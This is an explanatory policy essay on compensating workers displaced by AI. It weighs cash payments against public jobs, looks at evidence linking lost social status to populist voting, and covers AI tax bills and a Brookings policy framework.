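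Suppose the government has 600 billion dollars a year to spend. If it divides the money among 10 million displaced people, Ruth gets 60,000 dollars. If it divides the money among all 260 million adults, she gets about 2,300, and so do Daniel, Amy and the insurer's shareholders. Only the narrower scheme comes close to replacing a professional's salary. Amy would get nothing from that scheme if it covered only people who had lost a job, but 2,300 dollars a year would do little for her either. She would gain more from money spent on entry-level jobs.

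### Slowing automation or sharing its gains

Defenders of the distribution account would usually let the insurer use the software and tax the savings, while supporters of the status account are more willing to slow its adoption. In the accountant's case, a law reserving her work for people cost less than compensating her only if she valued the job's non-pay benefits highly. If software could do Ruth's work for 20,000 dollars a year, a law that kept her in her old job would cost the insurer and its customers 60,000 dollars a year.

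If the price of the software falls to 5,000, the law costs 75,000 a year, as much as a public job in Sperling's plan. A public job would provide something people were not getting before, such as care for a relative with dementia, while the law provides only decisions the software would have made anyway. The case for keeping people in their old jobs therefore weakens as software gets cheaper, unless human decisions are better or patients have a moral claim to them.

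A short delay is easier to defend than a permanent ban. Casar (2026) argues in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that slower adoption of AI by large companies would give workers more time to adapt, and calls it "a feature as much as a bug". A five-year delay would help a 60-year-old analyst most, since she might retire before the insurer replaced her. It could even harm Amy, who might spend those years training for a job that was about to disappear.

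### What counts as success

If the government replaced Ruth's whole salary and she never worked again, that would be a success under the distribution account but a failure under the status account. If she took a public job at 50,000 dollars, the employment figures would improve, but she would still earn 30,000 dollars a year less than before.

Casar's stated goal is to keep AI from raising the unemployment rate, but that rate would show no harm to Daniel, or to Amy if she found work in a café. To know whether compensation works, a government would have to follow displaced people's incomes for years, as economists did after the China trade shock. It would also have to ask people whether they have kept their standing.

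### Payments or jobs for ten million people

Ten million displaced people is a plausible number to plan for. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND, gives an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is the work of roughly 17 to 25 million people, some of whom would find other jobs.

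The government could pay each of the ten million 60,000 dollars a year, which is close to the 59,300 that would compensate someone on Ruth's salary who valued the job's non-pay benefits modestly. Or it could give each of them a public job at Sperling's cost of 75,000:

payments: 10 million × $60,000 = $600 billion a year

jobs: 10 million × $75,000 = $750 billion a year

The jobs cost 150 billion dollars more than the cash payments, or 15,000 dollars more per person. They break even if each job produces 15,000 dollars more value than the same person would have produced unpaid while receiving cash, for example by looking after a grandchild. Over 2,080 hours a year, that is about 7.20 dollars an hour.

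For work such as caring for disabled people, this seems a low bar. In the OpenResearch trial, people who received cash spent most of their freed time on leisure, which suggests that unpaid work would not raise the bar much, although this was only an hour or two a week. The bar is harder to clear if a town uses the programme to pay for staff it would have hired anyway, because those jobs add nothing. It will also get harder if machines can do the work cheaply, since nobody would then value an hour of it at much more than the machine's price.

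This calculation covers only the budget and what the jobs produce, not what Ruth would prefer. She earns only 50,000 of the 75,000 in the public job and has less free time than she would with the payment. The logarithmic formula can convert the public job into an equivalent payment if we assume that it has the same hours and non-pay benefits as her old job.

| | Values the non-pay benefits modestly | Values them highly |
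|---|---|---|
| Payment as good as the $50,000 job | $37,100 | $61,100 |
| Compared with a $60,000 payment | $22,900 worse | $1,100 better |
| Value each job must yield to break even | $37,900 | $13,900 |

Public jobs are therefore a poor bargain for people who worked mainly for the money, unless the work is worth about 18 dollars an hour. They are a good bargain for people who loved working, provided the new job gives them what the old one did, which it might not for a displaced lawyer.

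The obvious way to combine the two policies is to let people choose. If half took the payment and half took a job, the total cost would be 675 billion dollars a year. Both options would probably attract millions of people. A payment of 60,000 dollars is 75 per cent of Ruth's old salary, and in Jacobs's survey a slight majority of workers said they would leave their job for 80 per cent of their salary or less.

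Offering displaced workers both a payment and a public job could also make each policy less effective. Long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they retired, apparently because nobody expected them to work any more. If public jobs were available, neighbours might think less of a displaced worker who took the payment instead. A comfortable payment might in turn make people in public jobs wonder why they bother working. No study has offered displaced people both and measured what happened.

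Either scheme would need funding just as displacement was reducing tax revenue. Wenger reports that taxes on labour raise about two-thirds of federal revenue, and that AI is likely to hit highly paid workers hardest. The size of the loss depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices. Public jobs would only partly solve this, because the government would be collecting income tax on wages it had paid itself.

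### Lost status and populist votes

Any policy a government chooses has to survive elections, and displacement may change how people vote. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, studied support for right-wing populist parties, which portray politics as a conflict between honest people and a corrupt elite and usually oppose immigration. They used surveys in which people placed themselves on a ten-point ladder of social position, so the answers show how much respect people think they receive.

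In 15 European countries in 2009, a person of medium-low status had about an 11 per cent chance of having voted for such a party, against about 6 per cent for a person of medium-high status. The difference remains after allowing for income, education, occupation and whether the person had a job. People of low status were also more hostile to immigrants and more supportive of limits on imports.

Gidron and Hall then found that, between around 1990 and 2014, men aged 30 to 65 without a college education slipped on the ladder relative to their country's average in ten of twelve countries. Women gained on men in nine. Gidron and Hall think that the loss of secure factory jobs explains part of the men's decline and that women's rise may explain another part. If so, a government could not restore everything these men have lost without pushing women back down.

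The best evidence about people like Daniel comes from *The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020), a study of routine workers, whose factory and office tasks follow set procedures and are easy to automate. They make up 25 to 30 per cent of the workforce in rich countries. Most do not lose their jobs to machines. Their occupations shrink mainly because people leave or retire and employers hire fewer replacements, much as firms are now hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI.

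Kurer followed individuals over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and compared those who stayed in routine work with those who left it by different routes. Support for right-wing populist parties came from a sense of slipping down the social order rather than from unemployment or hardship. People who held on in a threatened occupation worried about their standing, while people who lost their jobs tended to react with economic demands. In an earlier version of the study, support for these parties faded once people left their routine jobs, whether they moved to something better or worse.

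Kurer suggests, as one possible interpretation, that traditional welfare policy might not be effective against right-wing populism. Jacobs goes further, citing Kurer and a 2019 study by the political scientist Jane Gingrich to ask why welfare benefits and income transfers have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties.

This is weaker evidence against the distribution account than it first appears. The workers in Kurer's study whose worries drew them to these parties had kept their jobs and so never received unemployment benefits, which means their case can't show that compensation fails the people who receive it. But the finding is just as discouraging for anyone who hopes public jobs would calm the backlash, because these workers already had jobs. Of the policies in the table, only a say in how employers use AI would have helped them directly.

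Gidron and Hall acknowledge that their evidence can't establish cause, and that changes in the parties explain part of the shift. Over three decades, centre-left parties moved to the right on economic policy, which gave working-class voters who wanted more redistribution fewer reasons to support them. Populist parties moved to the left on economics, and their promises of jobs and protection became more believable. If this is the main explanation, voters still cared about money but had no party to vote for that was offering it.

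*Who Is Left Behind?*, a study of voting for the populist radical right, proposes another cause that connects the two accounts. It separates a loss of position in the income distribution from a fall in income, and finds that the loss of position is the main economic driver of support for these parties. A worker whose pay rises by 5 per cent while everyone else's rises by 20 loses position without becoming poorer. In the earlier example in which AI doubles output, a transfer of 20 would restore workers' old income but leave them far behind the owners of the machines. On this explanation, that transfer might not prevent a backlash, while a transfer of 80, which restores workers' share, would have a better chance.

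Lost status does not always push people to the right. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* describes European surveys that asked people to compare their finances, political power and social status with 25 years earlier. Those who felt they had lost ground were more likely to support populist parties. People on the left felt less respected, while people on the right felt that their group had lost political power.

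It is uncertain whether professionals would react as routine workers did. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* describes the core supporters of the far right as people who feel they have something to lose, rather than people already at the bottom. That description fits a lawyer or a claims analyst well. But many lawyers live in large cities, where Gidron and Hall expect populists to do worse, and in Jacobs's survey people who feared for their industry were no more likely than others to plan to vote for a populist.

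### Which policies would last

Brookings names Social Security and Medicare as the American programmes that best show how a political bargain can outlast the people who made it. Nearly everyone expects to draw on them, as supporters of universal payments want. Recipients have also paid in during their working lives, so few people think of them as taking without giving, which is what supporters of the status account want. Amy is again a difficult case, because she has not paid anything in.

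Public jobs have a shorter record. The Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency on which Casar models his plan, closed in 1943, when war production had ended mass unemployment. That is a good way for a jobs programme to end if displacement is temporary. If AI displaces people permanently, legislators would have to keep funding the jobs even when most voters did not need one. Programmes for a narrow group look weakest, to judge by Trade Adjustment Assistance, which has accepted nobody since 2022.

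Laws that reserve work for people may last longest of all, and for worse reasons. Their cost never appears in a government budget, because customers pay it through higher prices. Members of the professions that benefit know exactly what they would lose if the laws were repealed, as the American Medical Association's long resistance to nurse practitioners suggests. A law meant to protect older analysts for five years could still be in force after all of them had retired.

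Brookings sees support in both parties for two ideas, expanding apprenticeships and helping more people own capital. Apprenticeships would give Amy a trade and a place among colleagues, and ownership would give all three a share of the gains. Neither would help Ruth much, because she is too far into her career to start again easily and needs an income sooner than shares could provide it.

### A tax on AI that pays for jobs

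Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went to two House committees in August, combines a tax from the distribution account with spending from the status account. The tax starts at 2 per cent of the value of a company's tokens or 3 per cent of its AI revenue. Osmonbekov reports that these rates would apply while unemployment was 5 per cent or less.

According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking site PolicyRisk, the bill's measure of unemployment also counts people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them, so Amy would count if she gave up looking. Grants would pay for jobs of at least 30 hours a week, with health cover comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A human would have to do the main duties of each job. Up to a fifth of the grant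 money could go to training.

The jobs would cover 17 fields, including child care, conservation and local news, and some might suit displaced knowledge workers better than care work would. Amy could become a reporter, but like the historian in a guaranteed job, she might know that a machine could do the work.

The starting rates would not pay for many of these jobs. If AI companies sold a trillion dollars' worth of services a year, a 3 per cent tax would raise

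3% × $1 trillion = $30 billion

which pays for 400,000 jobs at 75,000 dollars each. To employ ten million people from the same sales, the tax would have to take 75 per cent of them. Long before then companies would raise prices and customers would buy less AI. That would save some old jobs and leave less money for new ones. Slowing AI and raising money from it are both aims of the bill, and each makes the other harder to achieve.

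Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a direct tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that they would rather reform taxes on capital in general. Casar wants to tax AI directly because employers may dismiss people years before AI companies make a profit, and a tax on profits would raise nothing from those companies until then.

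The computer scientist Serena Booth makes a different argument in Representative Greg Casar's announcement of the bill. She says the tax will raise little revenue if AI does not replace millions of people, and the money will be there if it does. This is similar to Korinek and Lockwood's case for a public wealth fund, and it holds as long as AI sales rise together with job losses. But companies could buy a great deal of AI without dismissing anyone, or one cheap model could displace many people.

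The bill would do almost nothing for Daniel. It would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects on work beyond lost jobs, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary work. His pay, hours and contract have not changed, so he would not appear in those figures either.

Semafor reported in August that House Democrats were keen to act on AI if they won the House in the autumn. The party did well in the midterm elections, but pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Casar would have to reintroduce his, and a Republican president could veto it.

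Senator Mark Kelly's bill combines the two accounts differently. It would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies and spend the money on higher unemployment benefits and programmes for workers (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Unlike Casar's bill, it would replace more of Ruth's income while she looked for a job.

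### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings' June 2026 framework is broader than either bill. It argues that no single policy will be enough, because AI will affect industries, regions and kinds of worker differently and at different times.

| Type | Purpose | Examples | Account it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow automation to buy time | Illinois's ban on replacing community college teachers with AI | Status |
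| Steers | Influence what employers and workers choose | Bills in New York to tax firms that replace staff, or to withhold subsidies from them | Status |
| Buffers | Reduce hardship after job loss | Unemployment insurance, a right to retraining | Distribution |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns wealth | Public wealth funds, a four-day week | Both |

Like the status account, Brookings criticises proposals that replace income "for a time" but not purpose, dignity and social connection. It also adopts the distribution account's idea that the public should own part of the wealth AI creates. One of its models for a better safety net is the Danish system, which protects people rather than particular jobs. Employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, but unemployed people receive generous benefits and the state actively helps them find new jobs. Ruth would do well there,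 and Amy might too if the help extended to people looking for a first job.

The framework neither estimates what its policies would cost nor ranks them, so it doesn't settle what to do when they compete. Policies that slow automation reduce the profits that a wealth fund would share out, and public jobs and generous benefits would compete for the same tax revenue. One answer is to use the policies at different times, as Korinek and Juelfs suggest for job support. A government could slow some kinds of automation and put money into insurance now, buy shares while they were still fairly cheap, and pay dividends to everyone if work became scarce. It would have to lift the restrictions on automation once they had served their purpose, against the wishes of the people they protected.

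Steers are the part of the framework that could reach Daniel. Brookings wants workers to have more influence over how employers use AI, and cites the agreement that Hollywood's screenwriters won by striking in 2023. But fewer than 6 per cent of US private-sector workers belong to a union, and an earlier Brookings study found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. Daniel would have to ask for the disputed claims on his own, and if he made too much trouble, the insurer could offer his job to Ruth.
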